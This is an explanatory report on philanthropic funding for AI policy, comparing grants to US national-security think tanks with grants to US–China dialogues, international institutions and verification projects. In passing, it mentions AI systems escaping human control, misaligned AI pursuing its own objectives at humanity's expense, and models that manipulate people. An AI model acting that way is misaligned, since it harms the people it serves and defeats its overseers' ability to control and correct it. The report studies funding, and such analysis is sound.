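# Funders that back both national-security and international-cooperation work on AI policy

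## What are security-oriented and cooperation-oriented AI policy work, and why might they conflict?

AI policy work is research, advocacy and diplomacy that tries to change how governments handle artificial intelligence. Some of its funding comes from philanthropists who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through war, misuse or systems that escape human control. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving and some smaller funders support national-security think tanks in Washington. They also fund talks between American and Chinese experts, and research on how countries could make and verify agreements about AI. Helping the United States stay ahead of China is a different aim from helping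 the two countries slow down together, so it is not obvious why one funder would support both.

### Security-oriented work and export controls

Security-oriented work is AI policy work done for or about a state's national security. People who do it study what rival states can build, advise on protecting AI models against theft, and propose or criticise export controls, which are government rules that restrict sales abroad. In AI, these controls mostly cover advanced chips, because developers need very large numbers of them to train and run the strongest models.

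Congressional testimony is a typical product of security-oriented work. In *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking machines are among the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. Other work is closer to legal commentary. In *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kevin Kurland (2026) assessed a new chip rule the day before it took effect.

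The Congressional Research Service describes the American system of export controls in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A 2018 law lets the President control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, lists these items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the reason for the control and the destination. The outcome of an application depends heavily on how officials review it. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from refusal, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review they can allow a sale that meets set conditions. Until January 2026, the bureau applied the presumption of denial to Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200, the company's second-best AI chip. It then moved the H200 and similar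 chips to case-by-case review and required testing in an American laboratory.

Ten months later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened a different part of the system, which had let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in third countries without importing a chip. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the bureau wanted to stop such arrangements from getting around the existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also extends licensing to shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with exceptions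 for American-owned customers.

### Cooperation-oriented work, diplomacy and verification

Cooperation-oriented AI policy work is meant to help rival states agree. Its most familiar form is dialogue. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, separates official talks between governments (track 1) from unofficial talks between people outside government (track 2). When serving officials join informal meetings with outside experts, diplomats call it track 1.5.

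The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, records a $100,000 contribution to US–China talks that Brookings organises. R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue lets participants try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that officials rarely have time to develop such ideas themselves. His colleague Ryan Hass described progress as jagged, with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden gains.

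Funders hope that some of this will feed into track 1. Founders Pledge points to the Pugwash conferences of scientists during the Cold War, which it credits with leading to several arms control treaties, though official negotiators also had their own reasons to sign. Official talks on AI started badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the United States sent technical experts to the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to try again, with what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they had also agreed on a direct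 channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

Cooperation-oriented work also includes designing international institutions. At a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026, Edelman heard calls for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. He doubted that one body could do the job, partly because international organisations move slowly and partly because private companies, rather than states, build AI.

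Inspection of that kind is an example of verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Suppose the United States and China promised not to train models above a certain size. Each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were running, and neither would take the other's word for it. Edelman says that even the Brookings–Tsinghua talks rest on mutual interest, not trust. Without some way of checking, a government that kept its promise would have to worry that the other was breaking it.

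### How the two can work against each other

The usual argument that they conflict starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In an example from Founders Pledge, Nation B would like to test its AI systems carefully, but it suspects that Nation A is about to deploy something unsafe, so it cuts its own testing to keep up. This can happen even if both nations are cautious, as long as each believes the other is racing. In the 1950s, American experts thought the Soviet Union had built a large stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four, against roughly forty American missiles.

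Chip controls could set off such a spiral. An American official may see them as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival's army, while a Chinese official may see them as an attempt to hold China back and respond by investing heavily in domestic chips. A think tank that wins tighter controls may therefore make work harder for the organisers of a dialogue, even if the same funder supports both.

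Dialogue can also harm security. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that dialogues might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal capabilities that a country meant to keep secret. Founders Pledge accepts that dialogue can leak information but thinks more exchange is generally better than less, because a government that knows little about its rival plans for the worst case. So the disagreement is partly about facts. Dialogue makes both countries safer if an accurate picture of the other side usually calms people, but not if it usually shows them something to fear or copy.

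Governments can still do both at once. The November 2026 chip rule took effect on the 19th, the day Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the understanding. This account comes from one of the parties, the day after the meeting. It shows that restrictions and talks can coexist in the short term, but it is little evidence of whether either would have gone further without the other.

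### Karnofsky's "caution" and "competition"

People who worry about AI catastrophe were arguing over a similar choice before advanced chip controls existed. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about how to prepare for AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes.

The "caution" frame is about how the technology arrives. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue their own objectives at humanity's expense, as the worst outcome. The next worst is a world in which countries with extremely advanced technology race to outpace or attack one another. Better outcomes require negotiation, and the best requires enough coordination for everyone to delay irreversible steps and think. Someone with this view might fund an AI version of the Pugwash conferences,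 push back against hawkish foreign policy, or discourage governments from investing heavily in AI research.

The "competition" frame focuses on who develops powerful AI first, because the leading country's government and the people running the leading laboratories could end up making decisions for everybody else. Someone with this view might promote AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or help laboratories with wise leaders move faster. Karnofsky thought the two frames often lead to contradictory recommendations, so work that looks important in one looks harmful in the other.

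He feared that people would overrate competition by default, and his reasons were mostly about psychology and incentives:

- People find it more stirring to help good guys beat bad guys than to avert a bad outcome for everyone that has impersonal causes.
- They are too confident about which countries, organisations or people are the good guys.
- Speeding up a favoured country or company is exciting and can be lucrative, and holding back is much less so.
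- Falling behind a rival is easy to picture, whereas the dangers that caution emphasises are abstract, and misaligned AI in particular sounds like science fiction.

Karnofsky wrote that the practical danger was that people would play down misalignment and rush out unsafe systems. These are reasons to expect a bias, but they don't settle which frame is right. He said that he took both seriously and remained quite uncertain which mattered more. Much depended on how hard it is to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions. In an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the danger ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

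He also called the dichotomy a simplification. A cautious person might want one country to hurry now to gain a big enough lead that it can slow down later. For the same reason, his frames don't exactly match security-oriented and cooperation-oriented work. Protecting a model against theft, for example, is security work, but it may appeal to someone who wants the leading developer to have time for testing.

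Karnofsky had unusual power to act on these views. Open Philanthropy adopted a two-CEO structure in 2021, and Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep overseeing its grants on risks from advanced AI. The arrangement had ended by July 2023, when Karnofsky (2023) published *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*. Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024. The post setting out these views was a personal blog post rather than a grantmaking policy, but few documents show as directly how someone in charge of the money saw the choice.

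By July 2025 Karnofsky was putting more weight on which country leads in AI. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he called an American lead a legitimate goal. One reason was that if two countries are nearly level, whichever breaks a deal could win, so a country with a large lead may be better placed to propose one. He rejected using the lead to crush everyone else. He was by then working at Anthropic, an AI company that his wife co-founded, and had a large financial stake in it. Anthropic has since made the case for leadership more forcefully, arguing in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. In the 2025 interview Karnofsky also said that almost anything one does in AI could have unintended bad effects. This is a strong form of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing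 whether achieving a goal would make outcomes better or worse.

### Three levels at which to classify a grant

A grant may count as security-oriented or cooperation-oriented depending on whether one classifies it by the type of institution that receives the money, the content of the project, or the effect on policy. Grant databases usually list the recipient and include some information about the project's content. The effect is much harder to establish and may take years to appear.

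In a hypothetical case, a foundation gives $400,000 to a defence think tank in Washington, which uses it to bring retired American officers together with Chinese experts to discuss AI in nuclear command. The recipient is a security institution and the project is cooperation-oriented, but the result could serve either security or cooperation. The participants might work out shared definitions that diplomats later adopt, or the Americans might learn more about where Chinese laboratories are weak, which Congress then uses to design tighter chip controls.

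Both halves of the example have real counterparts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, joined track 2 talks with Chinese participants soon after leaving the Defense Department. He recalled in comments published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) that it took the Americans a while to see that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials have defended AI safety talks by arguing that they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

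### Three explanations to test

A funder may back both kinds of work as a hedge, deliberately funding work suited to different possible futures so that its portfolio does tolerably well in each. Chip controls might matter most if relations between the US and China stay hostile, while dialogues might matter most if the two governments become willing to bargain. If the funder is hedging, its leaders have probably described such futures somewhere and divided the money with them in mind.

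A funder could also end up with this mix without planning it. Its staff may disagree about China, or its leaders may let separate teams and donors choose their own grants. If so, we should find that one team or donor chose most of the security grants and another chose most of the dialogues.

Alternatively, funding both kinds of work may be less puzzling than it seems. Some critics call these funders hawks and others call them soft on China, and both may be judging by the recipients' names. If observers have exaggerated the contrast, many grants to security institutions should pay for work that an agreement between states would also need.

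More than one of these explanations can be true of the same funder. For example, its leaders might tolerate disagreement among their staff because it reduces the risk of backing only the wrong approach. A list of grants to both sides fits all three explanations equally well, so telling them apart takes evidence about who approved each grant, what reasons they gave and what the money paid for.

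## What has Coefficient Giving funded on each side?

Coefficient Giving investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors. It recommended the grants below under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Its descriptions of them are often only a sentence or two long, so it is most practical to sort them by type of recipient. The exception is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which works on all kinds of foreign policy. Its two grants count as cooperation because they pay for research on international AI governance. "Mixed" covers recipients that do both kinds of work, and projects that could serve either side.

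| Side | Recipient and purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | CSET, launch | January 2019 | $55,000,000 |
| Security | CNAS, AI and security projects | October 2020 | $116,744 |
| Security | CSET, general support | January 2021 | $8,000,000 |
| Security | CSET, general support | August 2021 | $38,920,000 |
| Security | CNAS, AI policy and governance | July 2022 | $5,149,398 |
| Security | RAND, at its president's discretion | April 2023 | $5,500,000 |
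| Security | RAND, at its president's discretion | October 2023 | $10,500,000 |
| Security | RAND, at its president's discretion | April 2024 | $2,500,000 |
| Security | RAND, at its president's discretion | August 2024 | $6,000,000 |
| Security | Institute for Security and Technology, chip export controls | early 2025 | $240,597 |
| Security | CNAS, AI policy and governance | 2025 | $8,324,325 |
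| Security | RAND | September 2025 | about $10,000,000 |
| Security | CNAS, planning grant | – | $24,350 |
| Cooperation | Carnegie Endowment, international AI governance | March 2022 | $597,717 |
| Cooperation | CIGI, Global AI Risks Initiative | July 2024 | $300,000 |
| Cooperation | Carnegie Endowment, international AI governance | April 2025 | $443,732 |
| Cooperation | Safe AI Forum, two grants | – | $1,167,513 |
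| Cooperation | Simon Institute | – | about $1,460,000 |
| Mixed | CNAS, working group on military AI | September 2021 | $101,187 |
| Mixed | University of Illinois, secure AI audits | early 2025 | $615,000 |
| Mixed | IAPS, general support | April 2025 | $11,510,081 |
| Mixed | Stanford CISAC, AI and strategic stability | – | $365,361 |
| Mixed | Stanford CISAC, planning grant | – | $67,000 |
| Mixed | Rethink Priorities, hardware security features | – | $154,801 |

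### Security institutions

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, received about two-thirds of the security money. Open Philanthropy paid to create it in 2019. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, CSET's staff planned to start with AI, follow technology in countries of interest to American policymakers, brief officials, and train people for policy jobs. The first director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, and the lead analyst had covered Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, as examples of its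 support for training and advice on issues such as "great power technology competition".

RAND is far larger, and American federal agencies sponsor most of its research. Matheny was its president by April 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for him to spend as he chose. He started a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Six months later Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million for him to allocate. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that he spread this money more widely, including to RAND's graduate school and a new research centre on China. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave a further $2.5 million for the training programme and the research fund.

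Matheny put the next gift, $6 million in August 2024, into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy said this gift followed support in July 2024. The table omits the July support, so RAND's true total is probably higher. Funding for CSET's launch and the first four RAND gifts put $79.5 million, more than half of the security total, into institutions that Matheny was running. The funder had known his work for years.

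CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, began with much less. Open Philanthropy gave it $24,350 to explore projects on AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* then records $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, who writes about military uses of AI. The first large grant, in July 2022, covered three years of work on AI policy. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* notes that Open Philanthropy revised the amount in April 2024. Good Ventures lists the grant that followed at $8.3 million, also over three years.

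The totals leave out one other grant to CNAS, of $400,352, which Open Philanthropy filed under global catastrophic risks in general. The grant was for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to talk to American officials and foreign security leaders about the risk of losing control of advanced technology. Including it would barely change the totals.

Only one of the security grants, $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is explicitly about export controls. It accounts for about one dollar in every 600 on the security side. The institute's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* describes a project to find out why compliance with the chip rules fails and to design stronger enforcement involving several American agencies and foreign partners. CSET, RAND and CNAS can also use their broader grants to study export controls,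 so the funder's total spending on the subject is uncertain, but Open Philanthropy's stated purposes for the grants don't support treating the $150 million as a budget for chip restrictions.

### Cooperation

The Safe AI Forum brings AI scientists from China and the West together to discuss safety. Good Ventures lists two grants to the forum and says only that they support "its work on AI policy". They are classed here as cooperation grants because of what the forum does. The Simon Institute, in Geneva, works with diplomats and UN bodies on governing AI. It received about $1.46 million, the largest cooperation grant in the table.

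Open Philanthropy supported the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Duncan Cass-Beggs directs the initiative, which promotes international cooperation on global-scale risks from AI. The grant is recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*, an entry in an outside database of grants.

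Open Philanthropy first gave the Carnegie Endowment $597,717 over two years for a project led by Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy. Sheehan's team won a two-year renewal in 2025 through an open request for proposals. The renewal was for research on "the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies", according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. RAND's president, by contrast, received gifts that he could allocate himself.

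### Mixed recipients

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received 90% of the mixed money. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* describes it as a think tank on AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance. Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to influence how people develop AI, and it can include both export controls and ways of checking compliance with an agreement. IAPS also wrote the paper on topics for track 2 dialogues mentioned earlier. General support lets IAPS's managers decide how to divide the $11.5 million among these subjects, so outsiders can't confidently split the grant between the two sides.

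The smaller mixed grants are hard to place for other reasons. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) has both security and cooperation in its name. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* describes a grant to study hypothetical scenarios in which AI affects strategic stability, broadly whether rival powers have reason to attack first. The database marks this entry as having failed a source check, but the grant is only $365,361, so an error would hardly matter. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* records an exploratory grant on how competition might affect the risk of accidents.

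Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, $154,801 for AI governance work focused on hardware security features. Researchers at the University of Illinois received $615,000 to apply zero-knowledge proofs to AI audits, according to a list of Open Philanthropy grants. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Both projects might help one government protect its technology or two governments check compliance with a deal.

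CNAS is also in this group because it used one grant for a working group that included Russian and Chinese experts (Good Ventures, *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*).

### Working out the ratio

On the security side, Coefficient Giving gave $101.9 million to CSET, $34.5 million to RAND, $13.6 million to CNAS and $0.2 million to the Institute for Security and Technology, a total of $150.3 million. That is about 38 times the $4.0 million it gave in cooperation grants.

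CSET has a very large effect on this result. Without it, the security total falls to $48.4 million and the ratio to about 12 to 1. These figures are worth considering because starting an institution is an unusual expense and nearly all of the other security money dates from 2022 or later. But CSET should not be ignored altogether, since Open Philanthropy never made a comparable investment in any of the cooperation recipients here.

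The mixed grants add $12.8 million to whichever side they join.

| Treatment of mixed grants | Security | Cooperation | Ratio | Ratio without CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $150.3M | $4.0M | 38 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Counted as security | $163.1M | $4.0M | 41 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Counted as cooperation | $150.3M | $16.8M | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

So most of the difference between 41 to 1 and 9 to 1 depends on how one classifies IAPS. Because the cooperation total is small, single grants can also change the ratio a lot. The main ratio of 38 to 1 would rise to about 60 to 1 without the Simon Institute's grant, and would fall by half with one more cooperation grant of $4 million.

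A still more generous count would include organisations that work on AI governance or global risks generally. Open Philanthropy's early 2025 list has $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $3.4 million in two grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and $2.3 million for Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes. If all of this counted as cooperation, along with every mixed grant, the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1, or 1.7 to 1 without CSET. This count is too broad, because much of these groups' work has nothing to do with agreements between rivals. But it shows that security institutions received more under any plausible way of sorting these grants, although how much more is much less certain.

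### Reasons to be careful with the ratio

Spending is a poor measure of how much a funder values each side, because the work costs different amounts. A funder that cared equally about both could spend ten times as much on one. CSET needed years of salaries for a large staff, while a dialogue needs organisers, travel and a venue. The CNAS working group, for example, brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe for about $101,000 over 18 months.

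The institutions' sizes also matter. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts its revenue at $469.7 million, from more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million gift would be about 2% of that. RAND could spend several more such gifts without difficulty, whereas a small dialogue organiser might not be able to spend a tenth as much. Large gifts also take little of a funder's staff time per dollar, particularly if the recipient decides how to allocate them.

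Comparing renewals avoids some of these problems, because they show what the same funder did once it knew a grantee. CNAS received about $1.7 million a year under its 2022 grant and $2.8 million a year under the next one, an increase of roughly 60%. Support for Sheehan's project at Carnegie fell by about a quarter, from $299,000 a year to $222,000. This is some evidence that the tilt towards security institutions is not due only to the cost of launching CSET. But the comparison covers only two grantees, and Sheehan may have needed less because he had found other donors.

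The published record is also incomplete. Longterm Wiki lists more than 2,600 grants by Coefficient Giving across all its causes, and several descriptions refer to earlier support that is missing from the table, including a 2024 grant to IAPS. The gaps have probably grown. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made with AI governance at least partly in mind, but a commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread started by Eric Dalva wrote that Coefficient Giving now features only selected grants on its individual fund pages. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses those public grants, and its compiler does not know the total for the unpublished ones.

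Unpublished grants could shift the ratio in either direction. Organisers of unofficial talks have good reasons to avoid publicity, especially if their Chinese participants could get into trouble at home. A think tank that advises the American government might also prefer not to publicise a donor whom some politicians dislike. Because the known cooperation total is so small, a few unpublished grants on that side would change the ratio far more than the same amount on the security side.

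An institution's name is also a poor guide to what its researchers conclude. Open Philanthropy backed CSET partly because it thought security officials were too preoccupied with technological superiority. The $150 million is best read as funding for institutions that advise the American security establishment, and only an unknown share of it as funding to help the United States compete.

### The growth of AI funding in 2026

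All the dated grants in the table date from when Coefficient Giving had much less to spend. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025.

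These amounts include money from donors other than Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that such donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) put the expected total for 2026 at $2 billion, so AI would make up about half. When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, it was still spending less each year on AI risks than on global health or scientific research.

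The AI grants that Coefficient Giving singled out in 2026 fund neither national-security nor international-cooperation work. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches how to align AI with human intentions. That grant is larger than the security and cooperation totals combined. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

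The old ratio may therefore no longer hold. If Coefficient Giving put 2% of a $1 billion budget into dialogues and international institutions, that $20 million would be five times the cooperation total in the table. Adding it to the older grants would lower the ratio from 38 to 1 to about 6 to 1, assuming no new money for security institutions, though they may well receive some. In July 2026 the organisation hired Caleb Watney to build a separate team for American AI policy, and the existing team became "AI Governance & International Policy", according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

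### The request for AI governance proposals

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026, gives a better idea of what the funder wanted than of what it spent. It invited applications in six areas:

- technical AI governance, which includes governing compute, testing models and protecting their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) against theft
- policy development, meaning government policies with enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
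- policies for the companies that build the most advanced models
- international AI governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis and the study of possible threats

International governance was therefore one of the six headings. Under it, Coefficient Giving wanted people to find routes to broad multilateral governance and to improve "coordination and cooperation among key state actors", which closely matches cooperation-oriented work. National security had no heading of its own, but a think tank could have proposed a study of export controls under policy development, or a project on protecting models under technical governance. Coefficient Giving set no budget for any heading, so international governance would not necessarily receive a sixth of the money.

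The request also gives some idea of how large a new cooperation grant might be. Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider renewing at a larger scale. Sheehan's 2025 renewal, at about $222,000 a year, was near the bottom of that range. An applicant seeking anything close to the $11 million a year that launched CSET would have needed another route, and the request generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. Since closing the request, Coefficient Giving has moved more staff time towards looking for important gaps itself.

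## Which other funders back both kinds of work?

Coefficient Giving is one of a small group of funders that have made AI grants for both kinds of work. A funder is included here if it has made at least two separate documented AI-related grants, one to a national-security institution or project and another to a dialogue, an international institution or a verification project. Grants on nuclear weapons count only if AI is part of their purpose.

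Two small grants, one for each kind of work, are enough to meet the rule. A funder that keeps its grants private may not qualify even if it funds both kinds, because the rule requires evidence of each. A dash in the table means that evidence for that side is missing, not that the funder has never made such a grant.

| Funder | Security side | Cooperation side | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
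| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | CNAS, $250,000; Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, amount unclear | Four grants in 2025, $490,000 | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Security Level 5, $34,000 | Verification hardware, $2.7 million; Simon Institute, $143,000 | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Chip hardware programme; gift to RAND | US–China discussions on AI and arms control, amount unpublished | Probably |
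| Hewlett Foundation | CSET, $275,000 | – | No |
| Packard Foundation | – | International Dialogues on AI Safety, $450,000 | No |
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | – | – | No |
| MacArthur Foundation | – | – | No |
| Eric Schmidt | – | – | No |

### Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

This fund pools donations from entrepreneurs and the public, and its main aim is to reduce competition between great powers. Its first AI grants went to dialogues. Besides the $100,000 for the Brookings talks, Founders Pledge gave €115,000 for meetings that INHR, which organises unofficial diplomacy, ran with a Chinese partner. Experts from the United States, China and other countries met in Thailand in May 2024 to discuss how AI might help people make biological and other weapons. Founders Pledge also recommended FAR.AI, a research organisation that then hosted the International Dialogues on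 AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The recommendation isn't a grant, so it doesn't count towards the rule.

Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants worth $1.67 million in total, spread across nuclear, biological and AI risks. Four of them are AI grants on the cooperation side:

- $200,000 to INHR for further talks between American and Chinese experts, on advanced AI and on its overlap with biosecurity
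- $140,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) to plan US–China dialogues on superintelligence and related threats
- $100,000 to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy to add advanced AI to its training for arms control specialists
- $50,000 for the Hoover Institution to work with Brookings on briefing administration officials about the US–China talks

Open Philanthropy paid IST to study the enforcement of chip export controls, with the aim of making restrictions on China work better, while another funder paid it to plan talks with the Chinese. Anyone sorting grants by recipient would classify both as security work.

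The fund's $250,000 grant to CNAS is harder to classify. It pays for a track 2 dialogue, but the participants come from the United States and its partners Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The agenda covers export controls, cyber threats, safety standards and the use of AI in biology. The three Asian partners do much of the world's advanced chipmaking, so American export controls work better if they cooperate. Founders Pledge files the grant under diplomacy and argues that any effective system for governing AI would need these countries. The grant counts as security work here because the recipient is a defence think tank and the talks don't include a rival.

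The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund has also supported the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university laboratory that researches dangerous military technologies. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* describes $1.86 million in seed funding for the lab. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that some of the lab's support came from the fund, but gives no amount. The lab's faculty directors include Janet Napolitano, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, and Michael Nacht, a former assistant secretary of defense. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, in early 2024 the lab presented the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI companies evade American chip controls. On the cooperative side, researchers affiliated with the lab have worked with a UN institute on ways for countries to reassure each other about military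 AI.

So the fund backs both kinds of work, but its balance is very different from Coefficient Giving's. In 2025 it gave about twice as much to AI cooperation as to AI security, and even its security grants have a diplomatic element. Its choice of dialogue hosts also seems to have been partly political. Founders Pledge had complained that too few of them represented right-of-centre American views, although Republican administrations had passed most of the important arms control treaties. It then paid for the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution to join the Brookings work, and wanted IST to find topics that would "resonate with the current U.S. administration".

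By the end of 2025, the fund had granted $3.6 million in total, less than Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND's president. But Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. In 2025 the fund spent $640,000 on talks between Americans and Chinese or Russian experts, including $250,000 for a dialogue on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. If the estimate is right for that year, the fund supplied between 16% and 64% of the total. There are too few dialogues for a large funder to spend as much on them as on think tanks.

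Money that passed through Founders Pledge did not necessarily come from the fund. Tax data compiled in Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* show that Founders Pledge's American charity paid RAND $1.0 million and the Safe AI Forum $540,000 in 2024. The charity gave away $26.3 million that year, many times what the fund had granted since it began, so most of the money must have come from other donors. This report therefore does not count either payment as evidence that the fund backs both kinds of work.

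The fund's interests have also changed. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling over $1 million, none of them to a national-security institution or a dialogue between rivals. The largest was $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office can use to enforce European law. Another $100,000 went to a British think tank to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. The fund had nearly $7.5 million unspent in December 2025, so it could quickly change its overall mix of grants.

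### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, and several outside recommenders help set the amounts. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Since the money belongs to the donors, it makes more sense to apply the rule to Tallinn than to the fund.

Tallinn's largest documented contribution to international cooperation is for verification technology. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) reports a $4.1 million round for chip hardware that could check compliance with agreements on AI. Tallinn gave $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. All of Tallinn's money went to three companies. The largest share, about $1.2 million, went to Earendil for two projects, and about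 $1.1 million went to Amodo Design.

On the security side, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026 that Tallinn give $34,000 to Security Level 5, an organisation named after the highest grade in a RAND scheme for protecting AI models against theft. That grade is meant to withstand the most capable states. The grant is small but enough to count Tallinn as backing both kinds of work, because in the same round he was due to give $143,000 to the Simon Institute, which Coefficient Giving also supports.

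Tallinn may have spent much more on security than that. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Institute for Security and Technology* records a $400,000 grant from him to IST in 2024 but doesn't state its purpose. RAND names him among donors who gave at least $100,000 for particular uses in its 2025 financial year, but it doesn't publish what he funded, and it works on health and education as well as defence. He has also given just over $1 million in general support since 2025 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington technology policy think tank whose interests extend well beyond national security.

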